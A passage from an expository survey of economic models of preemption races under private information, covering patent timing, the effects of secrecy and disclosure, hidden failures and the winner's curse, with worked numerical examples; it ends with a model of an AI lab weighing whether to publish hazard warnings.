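In the example, an improvement adds 1 a year on average at any state, so the equation reduces to

z(t) = 1 / [0.1 + s(t) + j(t)].

At the start, the rival has nothing and can reach the threshold only with one huge improvement, which has probability e^(−z). No rival is just below the threshold, so s is zero. The starting threshold therefore solves 0.1z + ze^(−z) = 1. At z = 10 the left side is 1.0005, so the solution is slightly below 10, and a firm begins almost as patient as it would be alone.

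In the distant future, a rival that is still silent is almost certainly just below the threshold, where any improvement at all would make it claim. Then j is 1, the threshold has stopped moving, and 1.1z = 1, which gives z = 0.91. Solving the equation numerically fills in the path between these two values:

| Year | Threshold | Chance that a silent rival has nothing | Chance that its next improvement makes it claim | Chance that the race is still on |
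|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 100% | 0.005% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 62% | 8% | 94% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 44% | 23% | 71% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 25% | 39% | 30% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 7% | 58% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1% | 70% | 0.001% |
| limit | 0.91 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The fourth column shows why the threshold has to fall. A rival's silence is good news, because it rules out every state above the threshold. After two years, for instance, the chance that a rival has nothing is 14% given only the date, but 25% given its silence as well. But the rival has also had more time to improve, and this effect is stronger. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that a rival known to be below any given level is likely to be closer to that level at later dates. The proof assumes that the distribution of improvement sizes is log-concave, as exponential distributions are.

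Here a silent rival may have made substantial progress, just short of the amount that would make it claim, whereas in the market with random entry a long enough silence was proof that the rival had nothing.

The speed of the early fall is more surprising, because the rival is hardly dangerous yet. After six months, a firm at the threshold of 3.3 can expect its prize to grow by 30% a year. Interest accounts for 10 points of that, and the chance that an improvement makes the rival claim accounts for 8. The other 12 must come from the chance that the rival claims without improving, because the threshold has dropped to its level. Very few rivals have a state near 3.3 after six months, so the threshold must drop quickly to reach enough of them. This unravelling takes years, and the threshold never reaches zero, because neither firm knows whether the other is close to claiming.

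Half of all races in the example end within about a year and a half. A claim made at that date is worth 2.6 on average, compared with the 11 that a firm without a rival would wait for. The limiting threshold of 0.91 is useful for proofs, but almost no race lasts long enough to get near it.

One consequence is that the most valuable patents come early. A claim in the first six months must be worth at least 3.3, while one in year 5 may be worth only 1.4. A firm with a modest invention holds it back while waiting feels fairly safe, and patents it when waiting no longer does. The abstract of another version of *Preemption Games with Private Information* presents this as a strategic reason for the common wisdom that "big things happen fast". Someone looking only at patents would see a field in decline, even though both firms kept improving their work at the same average pace.

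### Setbacks, further rivals and other equilibria

Research sometimes goes backwards, as when a result fails to replicate or a promising compound turns out to be toxic. Seel and Strack (2016), in *Continuous time contests with private information*, allow for such setbacks in a contest among any number of players. Each player sees only its own progress, which drifts upwards with random ups and downs, and pays a running cost until it stops. It stops when it has done well enough to be optimistic about winning or badly enough to give up.

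But the prize in their contest goes to whoever stopped at the highest value, rather than whoever stopped first, as when several firms submit designs to a government buyer. A player therefore learns nothing about the others while the contest is running and has no reason to hurry. Its best choice depends on how good its own work is, not on how long the others have been silent. Players don't make the inference that lowers the threshold in a preemption race, which is also why setbacks are manageable. The threshold may not fall in a race that has both setbacks and a prize for the first claim.

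Hopenhayn and Squintani model only two firms. With more firms, the dangers from each rival would add up. If each of ten silent rivals were one improvement away from claiming, the limiting threshold in the example would drop from 0.91 to about 0.1, since 1 = (0.1 + 10)z. The model also gives both firms the same abilities. Unequal firms would presumably have different thresholds, just as the hare and the tortoise had different delays, but the 2011 paper does not derive them. It also treats the firms' successes as independent, although an advance in the underlying science might well help both at once.

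Equilibria of other shapes may also exist. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that at least one equilibrium has a falling threshold and that, under further conditions on the loser's payoff, all such equilibria share the same initial and final thresholds. They do not prove that the threshold must fall or that both firms must use the same one. Their result is weaker than Bobtcheff and Mariotti's for single breakthroughs, where every equilibrium produces the same distribution of entry dates. A threshold that rose for a while would be much harder to analyse because the shortcut for beliefs would fail, so the absence of such equilibria from the literature is not evidence that they don't exist.

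### Why stronger patents can delay disclosure

Alexander Graham Bell knew that competitors were working on a telephone and filing with the patent office. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016) recount in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* that he rushed in his own application before he had finished the invention, and that Elisha Gray filed notice of his own invention on the same day. A patent best fits the idea of a claim where the law rewards the first to file. The United States switched to that rule only in 2013. Before then, a firm that could prove in court when it had invented something had less reason to fear a faster applicant.

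In the 2011 paper, a firm that patents in state x gets

u(x) = αv(x) − c₀.

Here v(x) is the value of the invention, α is the share of that value the patent lets the firm keep, and c₀ is the cost of developing the invention into a product. The running cost c is now the cost of research.

Higher research costs lower the threshold because each additional month in the race costs more. In the earlier example, a research cost of 0.5 a year cuts the starting threshold from 10 to 4.5 and the limiting threshold from 0.91 to 0.45. Higher development costs raise the threshold because patenting triggers them, and a firm wants a better invention before it pays. Research subsidies therefore let firms stay in the race longer and delay their patents, while development subsidies lead firms to patent sooner.

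Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that the pharmaceutical and medical industries, where clinical trials make development exceptionally expensive, have the lowest patenting rate in one large set of American data. This agrees with the model, but drug companies differ from other firms in so many ways that a single industry is only weak evidence.

Stronger patents, meaning a higher α, affect when firms patent only because firms face costs that do not grow with α. Without costs, α would make no difference, just as doubling the payoff made none for a researcher with a maturing idea. A stronger patent makes research costs smaller relative to the prize, so the firm can better afford to continue its research. It also makes the development cost smaller relative to the prize, so the firm has less reason to put off paying it.

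Both effects appear in the limiting threshold. If improvements add 1 to the value of the invention on average, and the other numbers are as before, a firm late in the race patents once the value reaches

0.91 + (c₀ − 0.91c)/α.

Suppose that even an unimproved invention is worth 0.5, so patenting is always profitable. With a research cost of 0.2 a year and no development cost, increasing α from 0.5 to 1 raises the patenting threshold from 0.55 to 0.73, so firms patent later. With a development cost of 0.2 and no research cost, the same increase in α lowers the threshold from 1.31 to 1.11, so firms patent sooner.

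When the two costs are similar in size, a stronger patent can raise the threshold early in the race and lower it later. Hopenhayn and Squintani therefore prove their result only for cases in which one cost clearly outweighs the other and the loser's payoff is not too high. They also assume that no further races follow the patent. If later races build on the patented invention, stronger patents can still cause delay, provided that today's competitors are likely enough to drop out and be replaced.

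Evidence on this point is mixed. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite Josh Lerner's study of 177 changes in patent policy in sixty countries between 1850 and 2000. Lerner found some support for an inverted U, in which stronger protection brings more applications up to a point and fewer beyond it. The model can produce that decline, but so can other mechanisms, such as strong existing patents that block later inventors.

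Their 2016 paper returns to single breakthroughs and allows any number of firms. After a breakthrough, an invention improves at a known, slowing pace. In this setting, a stronger patent makes firms wait longer if it increases the gain from working another moment by more than it increases the expected loss from the delay, which consists of forgone interest on the prize and the risk of losing it to a rival.

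Hopenhayn and Squintani then extend this model to an endless series of races and fit it to American seed breeding in the late 1980s. They could observe costs, the number of firms and research times, but not how quickly a new seed gains value in the laboratory, so they chose that pace to match the durations and rates of return in the data. In the fitted model, the best research time for society is 43% longer than the actual one. Weaker patents would lengthen actual research times, mainly by reducing the number of competitors, although the 2011 result might suggest otherwise for an industry with high research costs. Weakening patents until the industry could support only two of its four firms would raise welfare by 46%, whereas weakening them without driving any firm out would raise it by only 5%.

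## Whether hiding progress speeds up or slows down release

Hiding progress delays release when competitors would otherwise have seen that their rivals were ready to claim. It can speed up release when a competitor would otherwise have seen that its rival had nothing to claim yet, and so had no reason to hurry. The best-known result, by Hopenhayn and Squintani, covers races in which every rival always has something to claim.

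### When every rival has something to claim

Hopenhayn and Squintani compare their race, in which firms accumulate improvements, with a public version in which both firms always see each other's progress. They conclude that the public race is shorter on average, so secrecy slows disclosure.

When firms can see each other's progress, both stop at the same moment. If one is about to claim, the other does better to claim too, since even a poor claim beats losing. If both believe the race is about to end, they therefore end it, so the public race has many equilibria. Hopenhayn and Squintani use the one in which firms wait longest, which is the most favorable to openness.

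Even then, the firms cannot wait long. Neither firm waits forever, so there must be some highest pair of states at which both still wait. From there, the next improvement by either firm ends the race. Suppose the firm that has just improved claims first. Each firm then faces the same danger as a firm very late in the hidden race, whose rival will claim after any improvement. It therefore waits only if its state is at most the limiting threshold, which was 0.91 in the earlier example.

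When states are visible, then, the firms start at the threshold level that they approach only after many years when states are hidden. Even a firm in state 5 whose rival has made no improvement cannot wait, because the rival can claim its own almost worthless invention at any moment and take the whole prize.

In the example, half of public races end within a little over nine months, compared with a year and a half when states are hidden. The winning invention is worth 1.9 on average, compared with 2.6 for a claim made a year and a half into a hidden race. If a coin toss decides between simultaneous claims, firms stop even earlier, once either state passes 0.45.

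The published theorem proves a looser limit: the public race ends by the time the two states add up to twice the limiting threshold, or 1.82 in the example. That limit alone does not prove that the public race is shorter, because one firm can pass the threshold of 0.91 while the sum is still below 1.82, as with states of 1.2 and 0.3. The last step of the proof treats the average time until either firm reaches a level as equal to the average time for one particular firm, but in the example these averages are about 1.0 and 1.9 years. The conclusion still holds when the loser gets a fixed amount, because each state must then stay below the limiting threshold. The proof does not establish it when the loser's payoff depends on the two states.

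The theorem also needs two extra conditions on payoffs. An improvement in a firm's own state must raise its gain from winning rather than losing by at least as much as an equal improvement in its rival's state changes that gain, and this must remain true when the two firms swap positions. Both hold if the loser gets a fixed amount. They can fail if the winner's product becomes the industry standard and hurts the loser badly enough. For example, each improvement to the winner's battery might reduce the loser's payoff by more than an equal improvement to the loser's own battery would have raised its payoff had it won.

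A more important assumption is that a firm can profitably claim before it has made any improvement. If it needed at least one, the hidden race would hardly change, because nobody claims below 0.91 there anyway. But in the public race, a leader that could react instantly would be safe until its rival's first improvement. Half of public races would then last at least about fifteen months, which would remove most of the difference between public and hidden races.

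### When the hidden item is a cost

Rivals may also hide something that never changes, such as their cost of entering a market. *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information* (Lambrecht and Perraudin, 1999) models two firms considering entry into a market that has room for one. Both see the market's income, which rises and falls at random, but each knows only its own cost of entry. The paper's example is Wal-Mart, which built discount stores in towns too small for a second one.

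Each firm enters when the market reaches a trigger level, and firms with lower costs have lower triggers. A firm learns from a rival's failure to enter only when the market reaches a new high. If the rival still hasn't entered, its costs must be higher than the firm previously thought, which is good news for the firm.

With an interest rate of 2.5%, no upward trend and volatility of 10% a year, a firm without a rival waits until the market is worth 1.56 times its cost. The extra 56% compensates it for giving up the chance to wait and see. Between two firms that know they have equal costs, unravelling brings entry forward to the break-even point, 1.00 times the cost. Hidden costs put the trigger somewhere between. Lambrecht and Perraudin work out a case in which the share of firms with costs above k falls in proportion to k^(−θ), so a higher θ means that costs are more alike. The trigger is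 then

1 + 1/(β + θ − 1)

times the firm's own cost, where β is 2.79 for these numbers. It is 1.30 when θ is 1.5 and 1.04 when θ is 24. Firms that know little about each other's costs therefore enter later than firms that know they are evenly matched.

But openness would usually reveal that the firms are not evenly matched. As Lambrecht and Perraudin point out, a firm that knows its rival has higher costs can wait until just before the rival would break even. If the rival's cost is 40% higher, the lower-cost firm waits until the market is worth 1.40 times its own cost, later than the 1.30 under secrecy. If the rival's cost is only 10% higher, the lower-cost firm enters at 1.10, earlier than under secrecy.

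With θ at 1.5, about two thirds of all pairs differ by more than 30%, and all of these enter later when costs are known. Hiding costs delays entry between close rivals and hastens it between unequal ones. The unequal pairs have the larger effect on the average, so the average trigger is lower when costs are hidden (1.30) than when they are known (1.40).

### When a rival may have nothing yet

A rival that has had no breakthrough is the extreme case of a weak rival. In Bobtcheff and colleagues' example of two researchers, with interest at 10%, growth in value at 5% and one breakthrough a year on average, each researcher lets her idea mature for 0.93 years when breakthroughs are secret. The comparison below uses their example but is not part of their analysis.

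Suppose both researchers see every breakthrough as it happens and can publish instantly. Whoever breaks through first knows she is alone, so she lets her idea mature. When her rival breaks through, the rival's new idea is worth nothing, but it would be worth a little the next day. Each would then want to publish just before the other, so the leader publishes at once. If her rival has not broken through after 13.86 years, she publishes anyway, because her paper has stopped gaining value.

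Let T be the time between the two breakthroughs. The leader's delay is T or 13.86 years, whichever is shorter. At a breakthrough rate of 1 a year, its average is

1 − e^(−13.86) = 1.00 years.

A paper that has matured for t years is worth e^(−0.1t)(e^(0.05t) − 1), or e^(−0.05t) − e^(−0.1t). Weighting this by e^(−t), the density of T, and adding it up over all possible delays gives the leader

1/1.05 − 1/1.10 = 0.0433.

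The cap at 13.86 years makes no visible difference to this figure. With secret breakthroughs, she gets the value of a paper that has matured for 0.93 years, which is 0.0434. Openness thus lengthens the average delay by about 7% and leaves the leader's payoff practically unchanged. The differences are larger where breakthroughs are rarer:

| Breakthrough rate | Delay if secret | Average delay if visible | Leader's payoff if secret | Leader's payoff if visible |
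|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 12.1 years | 12.9 years | 0.248 | 0.241 |
| 10% a year | 5.8 years | 7.5 years | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| 100% a year | 0.93 years | 1.00 years | 0.0434 | 0.0433 |

When breakthroughs are visible, the leader waits longer on average but earns less. Her delay depends on when the rival succeeds, which may be next week or in five years. Extra maturation brings diminishing returns, so the long delays do not make up for the short ones. At a rate of 1 a year, 61% of the visible delays are shorter than 0.93 years, and a few very long ones pull up the average. Openness would therefore make the typical paper in such a field less mature, although the average delay would be longer.

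Auction theory explains why secrecy shortens the average delay both here and in the race with hidden costs. Bobtcheff and colleagues note that their race has the same form as an auction in which risk-averse suppliers submit sealed offers and the cheapest offer wins. If progress is visible, the race becomes an open auction, where the strongest bidder only has to beat the runner-up's limit. Risk-averse bidders compete harder under sealed bids because each gives up some profit to make winning more likely. Diminishing returns to waiting have the same effect as risk aversion, so a researcher who can't see her rival's progress releases less mature work to reduce the risk of being preempted. But in Hopenhayn and Squintani's race, even the weakest rival can claim at any time, so a firm can't safely wait longer when it sees that its rival is weak.

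No one seems to have published a version of the calculation in which rivals can see each other's breakthroughs. The nearest equivalent is in Lambrecht and Perraudin's model, where the stronger firm waits until its weaker rival is about to become a threat.

The result depends heavily on the leader's ability to react instantly. Suppose a rival who breaks through tries to publish a raw idea immediately, and the leader gets her own paper out first with probability p. If p is one half, she will wait no more than 1.74 years, and the average time from the first breakthrough to the first claim falls to 0.82 years. If she can never react in time, the average falls to 0.61 years, and most races end with the publication of a raw idea. Openness lengthens the average delay only if p is at least 70%. A journal article takes weeks to write up, so a researcher who learns of a rival's breakthrough may already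 be too late to publish first.

Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found that when firms choose how much to invest, a tiny head start can drive out a rival that has no way of overtaking. But if firms monitor each other's research imperfectly, the one behind may get ahead before the leader notices, so both stay in the race.

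Bobtcheff and Mariotti's claim that private information reduces rent dissipation also depends on the choice of benchmark. In their open benchmark, both firms know from the outset that both are ready, so entry comes in year 13.9 of the market example, against year 14.4 at the earliest under secrecy. Under a different form of openness, firms see each other's breakthroughs as they occur. Both firms are then ready by year 13.9 in 56% of races, and one of them enters immediately. In the other 44%, at most one firm is ready, and it can wait. If a waiting firm can always enter ahead of a newcomer, the average entry date is year 17.3, compared with year 15.1 under secrecy. The waiting firm would have to react very quickly to do this, because a newcomer in this market can profit from entering at once.

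All of these comparisons hold the breakthrough rate fixed, but seeing a rival's progress may change how hard a firm works. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. When breakthroughs are visible, a rival's first one discourages a firm that has had none and makes a firm that has had one work harder. Secrecy can also slow discovery by preventing firms from building on each other's work, an effect that Kim and Poggi (2025) study in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*. A policy of openness could therefore make breakthroughs come sooner but lengthen the time between breakthrough and claim, or do the reverse.

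### Who gains from the delay

Hopenhayn and Squintani judge whether competitors benefit from secrecy by asking what the two firms would do as a team that pooled its information, maximised the joint payoff and shared it equally. The team faces no threat of preemption, so it only has to decide when to stop and let the firm with the better invention claim.

They prove that the team would continue at every pair of states below the limiting threshold. If the loser's payoff does not depend on the winner's state, the team would also continue wherever two secretive rivals would, at every date, so the rivals claim too early for their own good. If the winner's invention affects the loser, the team might stop sooner than the rivals early in the race, because a better winning invention could do the loser more harm.

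In the example, the team could always ignore the weaker project and wait, as a single firm would, until the other project's state reaches 10. A second project can only make waiting more attractive, so the team waits at least until one of the states passes 10, which takes roughly eight years. Secrecy adds much less delay, lengthening a typical race from nine months to a year and a half.

Hopenhayn and Squintani infer that secrecy benefits competitors by moving their timing closer to a team's. This is plausible in their race, where visible states push both firms almost to the bottom, but it does not hold everywhere. With visible breakthroughs, the average delay is closer to what a team would choose, yet the leader earns slightly less than under secrecy. And if a firm can always enter a market ahead of a newcomer, openness leads on average to later entry and higher profits. The average delay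 is therefore a poor guide to what competitors gain.

Users may prefer an earlier release than the firms do. Hopenhayn and Squintani expect secrecy to harm consumers when it delays market entry or the adoption of better production methods, because consumers benefit from frequent entry and improvement. Working as a team would suit the firms best but keep users waiting longest. However, a later claim also gives users a better product, and the model does not include how they weigh quality against speed. Hopenhayn and Squintani's estimates for seed breeding suggest that society would gain from longer research times there, so a delay that suits the firms does not necessarily harm everyone else.

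Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that industrial espionage was one reason American patenting accelerated from the mid-1980s. Cheap wiretapping and copying in the 1980s, and the internet in the 1990s, made it harder to keep results secret. Their theory predicts that firms will patent sooner, and accept smaller inventions, if they become more afraid that rivals know their progress.

The evidence for this is thin. The figure cited for the scale of espionage is an estimate from a company, Lexicon Communications, that economic espionage and trade secret theft cost American businesses more than $250 billion in 2005. This estimate does not show how much firms learned about their rivals' progress, or whether the firms most exposed to spying increased their patenting most. Espionage also differs from the openness in the model, because a spy who copies a design gives the rival the invention itself.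 Fear of that would make a firm patent early even if nobody were watching its progress.

Other explanations fit the same trend. Congress and the courts strengthened patents in the 1980s, and research may have become more productive. Hopenhayn and Squintani present espionage as an addition to these explanations. The fiercer race for priority that Bobtcheff and colleagues describe would also raise the patent rate, even if secrecy did not change.

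A comparison between industries is somewhat closer to the theory. Hopenhayn and Squintani report that mechanical and chemical firms hold many patents that later patents rarely cite, while computing and communications firms hold fewer patents with more citations. They argue that researchers in an old technology have a good idea of what competing laboratories can achieve, so they rush to patent small advances, whereas researchers in a new one follow different paths and know less about each other. However, patents in a fast-growing field also collect more citations because there are more inventors to cite them. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how much the firms in each industry knew about their rivals' progress.

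## Secret findings about a project's worth, and the choice to disclose

In the races discussed so far, every competitor knew that there was a prize to win. But a drug target may be useless or a theory false, and a rival who has found this out may keep quiet. Such silence is normal in science, where one study found that research with null results is 40% less likely to be published than research with significant results. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025) cite this figure in *Information disclosure in preemption races* and model a race in which competitors may hide their failures.

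### Why being first can be bad news

In the model, firms consider a project that is either good or worthless, and all of them initially believe it is good with probability p. Investing costs I. The first investor gets 1 if the project is good, and nobody else gets anything. Because I is larger than p, investing immediately would lose money on average, so the firms wait and run free tests. Each firm's tests reveal a worthless project at a random time, with constant rate b, but never find anything wrong with a good one. A firm therefore becomes more confident the longer its tests stay clean, but never certain. When a firm finds a failure, everyone hears of it immediately with probability x, and otherwise nobody else ever does.

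With two firms, the earliest date t at which anyone invests solves

p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−bt)[1 − x + xe^(−bt)]) = I.

The left side is a firm's confidence in the project when its own tests are clean and its rival has announced no failure. The paper's illustration sets p = 0.5, b = 0.8 (taken here as a rate per year) and I = 0.7, so a firm breaks even once it is 70% confident. If every failure is public, the firms learn from both sets of tests and reach 70% after 0.53 years. If every failure is secret, each firm learns only from its own tests and needs 1.06 years.

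Secrecy causes a further delay. Suppose that failures are secret and both firms plan to invest in year 1.06 if their tests are still clean, with a coin toss to decide who wins. Suppose also that 98 of 196 such projects are good. By that date, a firm's tests have exposed 56 of the 98 worthless projects and missed 42, so the firm still wants to invest in 140 projects, of which 98, or 70%, are good.

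But the rival's tests have exposed 24 of the 42 worthless projects that the firm's own tests missed. Both firms try to invest in the 98 good projects and the other 18 worthless ones, and the firm wins half of each group, 49 good and 9 worthless. It also wins all 24 that the rival has secretly abandoned. Only 49 of its 82 wins, or 60%, are good projects, so on average it pays 0.7 for something worth 0.6. Economists call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the value.

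If both firms planned to invest on the same date, either could escape the curse by investing a day earlier, because it would then win whatever its rival had found. So the firms cannot settle on a common date. In equilibrium, each picks its date at random, from year 1.06 onwards with no upper limit, and drops out if it finds a failure before that date.

A firm can then learn from the fact that its rival has not invested. By year 2, clean tests alone would make the firm 83% confident that the project is good, which is odds of about 5 to 1. The chance that the rival has not yet invested is 37% if the project is good, because the rival may have picked a later date, and 79% if it is worthless, because the rival may have found that out. The rival's inaction is thus about twice as likely for a worthless project, which cuts the odds to 7 to 3, or 70% confidence. At every later date, the firm's own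 tests raise its confidence and the rival's continued inaction cancels the increase.

The more often failures stay private, the later firms invest:

| Chance that a failure becomes public | Earliest investment | Average date of the first investment, if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | year 1.06 | year 1.53 |
| 20% | year 0.92 | year 1.31 |
| 80% | year 0.60 | year 0.68 |
| 100% | year 0.53 | year 0.53 |

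Secrecy delays the claim here because firms suspect that the rival knows something bad about the project. It also delays the claim when every rival has something to claim, but in that case firms wait because they don't see how dangerous the rival is.

### Why nobody profits either way

Expected profit is zero in every row of the table. To see why, suppose that one of two firms, A, expected a profit. Then A must have some chance of winning a good project even if it invests on the latest date it might choose. So its rival must sometimes plan to invest later than that, or not at all. Such a plan earns the rival nothing, because A will already have taken any good project. A firm randomises only between equally good plans, so the rival must earn nothing from all its plans.

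If only firm A made a profit, its rival could take that profit by investing just before the earliest date on which A might invest. Until then, the rival learns nothing bad about the project from A's inaction, so it is at least as confident as A. The assumption that only one firm profits therefore fails, and both earn nothing.

Public failures let firms learn faster, but competition makes them invest so much sooner that they are no better informed when they do. At least one firm invests in 43% of worthless projects, whatever the value of x. A planner who could choose the investment date would benefit from more disclosure, because the firms could then use the extra information instead of investing sooner in response to it.

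A planner may also weigh success and failure differently from the firms. In the example, a firm gains 0.3 from investing in a good project and loses 0.7 on a worthless one, so it breaks even when the project has a 70% chance of being good. A regulator might also value a success at 0.3 but count a failure as a loss of 1, perhaps because patients suffer. Each investment then gives the regulator an average loss of 0.09 (0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.09). Since the firms always invest at 70%, disclosure affects only the timing of this loss. The regulator wants the loss to come later, so it prefers that failures stay private. A planner who favors investment more than the firms do would want every failure made public.

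In *Negative results in science*, Bobtcheff, Mariotti and Lévy (2025) offer this as a reason not to force scientists to publish negative results, especially where competition is severe. The reason is weak, because in the model secrecy prevents no bad investments. At a discount rate of 10%, complete secrecy reduces the regulator's loss by only about 9%, and a regulator able to forbid the investment would avoid the loss altogether.

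### When a rival's failure is good news

The winner's curse arises because the project is equally good or bad for everyone. Bloch, Fabrizi and Lippert (2011), in *Learning and Collusion in New Markets with Uncertain Entry Costs*, instead study two firms whose entry costs are independent, so one firm's bad news is no evidence about the other's prospects. Each firm learns at a random time whether its own cost is low or high, then enters at once if it is low and never enters if it is high. A rival that has not entered has therefore either not yet learned its cost or dropped out, and the longer it stays out, the more likely it is to have dropped out.

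In one example, a market is worth 10 to a firm that has it alone and 4 to each of two firms that share it. Entry costs 1 or 14 with equal probability, news about costs arrives once a year on average, and interest is 10%. At the start, a firm that enters without knowing its cost expects to lose 0.23, while one that lets its rival go first expects to gain 1.36. If neither has entered after 1.3 years, a firm that still doesn't know its cost puts the chance that its rival has dropped out at 58%. Entering without knowing the cost is now also worth 1.36, so one of the firms does it. If the news had been public, both would have waited until they knew their own costs were low.

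In Bloch and colleagues' model, a rival's hidden news can only make that rival weaker, so firms enter earlier when they can't see each other's news. Bloch and colleagues contrast this with Hopenhayn and Squintani's race, where hidden news can only make a rival stronger.

Drug companies seem to draw both kinds of inference. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, examines how firms respond to the results of Phase 2 trials, the mid-stage tests of whether a drug works. When failures among drugs with the same mechanism of action increased by one standard deviation, a firm's probability of starting its own Phase 2 trial fell by 1.17 percentage points. When more competing drugs in the same therapeutic class failed, that probability rose by 1.86 points.

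The main result goes against the prediction that public failures speed up investment. After the US Food and Drug Administration tightened its rules on reporting trial results in 2017, the share of unsuccessful Phase 2 trials that firms reported rose from 60% to 75%, but the median time to complete a trial also rose, from 700 days to about 900. The share of Phase 1 trials that firms followed with another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to less than half.

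A before-and-after comparison could reflect other changes in the industry. However, firms were also less likely to start a trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported. This was true only after 2017, which suggests that they were waiting for the results. Clinical trials are expensive, so a firm that expects to read its rival's results has a reason to let the rival pay for the trial. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti's model leaves out this motive because its tests are free.

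### When investment is hidden too

All these inferences rely on seeing whether the rival has invested. In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022), rivals cannot see even that. Bai calls this a strategic Wald problem, after the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s studied when a lone investigator should stop gathering evidence and decide.

Two players pay for evidence about a risky project. A breakthrough proves the project is good, and a breakdown proves it is bad. Breakdowns come faster, so here too a player who sees neither grows more confident that the project is good. Each player eventually takes the risk or gives up without seeing the other's evidence or decision, and whoever takes the risk first earns more.

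A lone player would gather evidence until her confidence reached a fixed level. With an unseen rival, she gathers evidence up to a point and then stops at a random time. Her confidence in the project keeps growing, but it also becomes more likely that a rival has already beaten her to it. Players who start out fairly optimistic may gather no evidence and immediately randomise between taking the risk and giving up. This can happen even if evidence is free, because the rival may act while they gather it. Pessimistic players randomise over whether to join the race.

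Bai argues that players gather less evidence when they can't see each other invest, because hidden investment strengthens the motive to preempt. If so, hiding investment makes players act sooner, even though hiding failures makes them act later. But the two models also differ in other ways. For example, Bai's players pay for evidence, and in the main version the runner-up still profits from a good project.

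### Choosing what to reveal

Firms often choose how much to disclose. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti extend their model to let two firms disclose at different rates. Suppose, with the earlier numbers and no discounting, that one firm announces every failure and the other announces none. The secretive firm learns from both firms' tests, while the open firm learns only from its own. The open firm can't break even before year 1.06, so the secretive firm can safely wait until then, when it is 84% confident in the project. The secretive firm earns 0.086 on average. The open firm earns nothing and, in 57% of cases, never plans to invest.

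A firm therefore profits from silence because it makes the rival hold back, but only if the rival isn't silent too. If both firms conceal everything, or both reveal everything, profits return to zero. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that forcing all firms to disclose more can do harm when the loser gets little. They favour a moderate payment for reporting failures, under which each firm is as likely to reveal everything as nothing. A larger payment would lead both firms to reveal everything, and competition would then eliminate the benefit. Bobtcheff and colleagues admit that their analysis rests on a restrictive assumption, that firms can publicly commit to a disclosure policy before the race.

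Staying silent can also lead a rival to waste money. Kocourek cites a model by Akcigit and Liu in which a firm says nothing about a dead end so that its competitor keeps working on it. Competition seems to make drug companies more secretive. Kao (2025) found in *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* that the approval of a competitor's drug made a firm 13% less likely to report its own trial results.

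Good news can be worth revealing if it discourages the rival. Kocourek also lets firms prove that they have made their first breakthrough without giving away the technology, for instance by filming a working prototype. The news discourages a rival that is behind but spurs on one that has caught up, and the rival will never reveal its own progress in return. In numerical solutions, firms reveal a breakthrough at once if research is difficult, because the rival will probably stay behind for a long time. If research is easy, they never reveal it. At intermediate difficulty, each firm would like to reveal its breakthrough but prefers the other to go first. At every level of difficulty, firms do better when they can choose than when either secrecy or openness is compulsory.

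Disclosure can also change what a rival can patent. Patent offices compare an application with the prior art, which is what is already public. Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti (2000) argue in *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race* that a firm can publish findings to make a patent harder to get and so prolong the race. A firm that is behind gains time to catch up, although publishing also helps its rival and narrows what the firm itself could patent.

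A firm may also disclose to collect a reward for an intermediate result. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) studies a project with two stages, such as inventing an engine and then building an aircraft around it. The first stage may be impossible, and working on it costs money. A firm that solves it can disclose the solution and claim a reward, but then both firms can work on the second stage. If the firm stays silent, it works on the second stage alone, but the rival may solve the first stage too and be entitled to half the rewards.

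In the only symmetric equilibrium, firms disclose early successes, conceal later ones, and quit if they have had none by a certain date. In the paper's example, the first stage is worth 1 and the second 0.2. If the first stage is possible, a firm solves it at a rate of 1 per unit of time, and the rate for the second stage is 0.5. Disclosure is worth 1.1: the whole first reward and an even chance at the second. Silence is worth

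0.8 + 0.4e^(−1.5d),

where d is the time left until an unsuccessful rival would quit. Just before that date, silence is worth 1.2, because disclosure would rescue a rival on the point of giving up. Half a unit of time earlier, it is worth only 0.99. The two choices are equal when d is 0.19. With a research cost of 0.8, firms disclose until date 0.10, conceal until 0.29 and then quit. If the cost falls to 0.2, they disclose until 1.35 and quit at 1.54. The period of concealment stays the same length.

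This reverses the order in the race with maturing ideas, where researchers hold a result back at first and publish it later. It also means that a silent rival may already have succeeded. With the higher research cost, fear of this makes both firms quit so early that they solve a solvable first stage only 44% of the time, compared with 50% for a firm working alone.

The pattern depends on a large first reward. If the second stage were worth much more than the first, a firm would have no reason to disclose even an early success. Kim and Poggi similarly conclude that very large rewards for winning the whole race discourage firms from disclosing interim breakthroughs. So do strong prior-use rights, which let a firm keep using a secret invention after someone else patents it.

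### Warnings that speed up a rival

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a hazard in its own technology and must decide whether to publish it. A warning lets outside defenders reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. But a dangerous capability is also a sign of progress, so even a warning that contains no technical secrets may lead a rival laboratory to infer that the sender is advanced and bring forward its own research to catch up.

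In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories that find such evidence are advanced, compared with 22% of all laboratories. The rival gains by speeding up only if it thinks the laboratory that published the warning is at least 60% likely to be advanced. If every laboratory with evidence published it, that likelihood would be 70%, so the rival would speed up after each warning.

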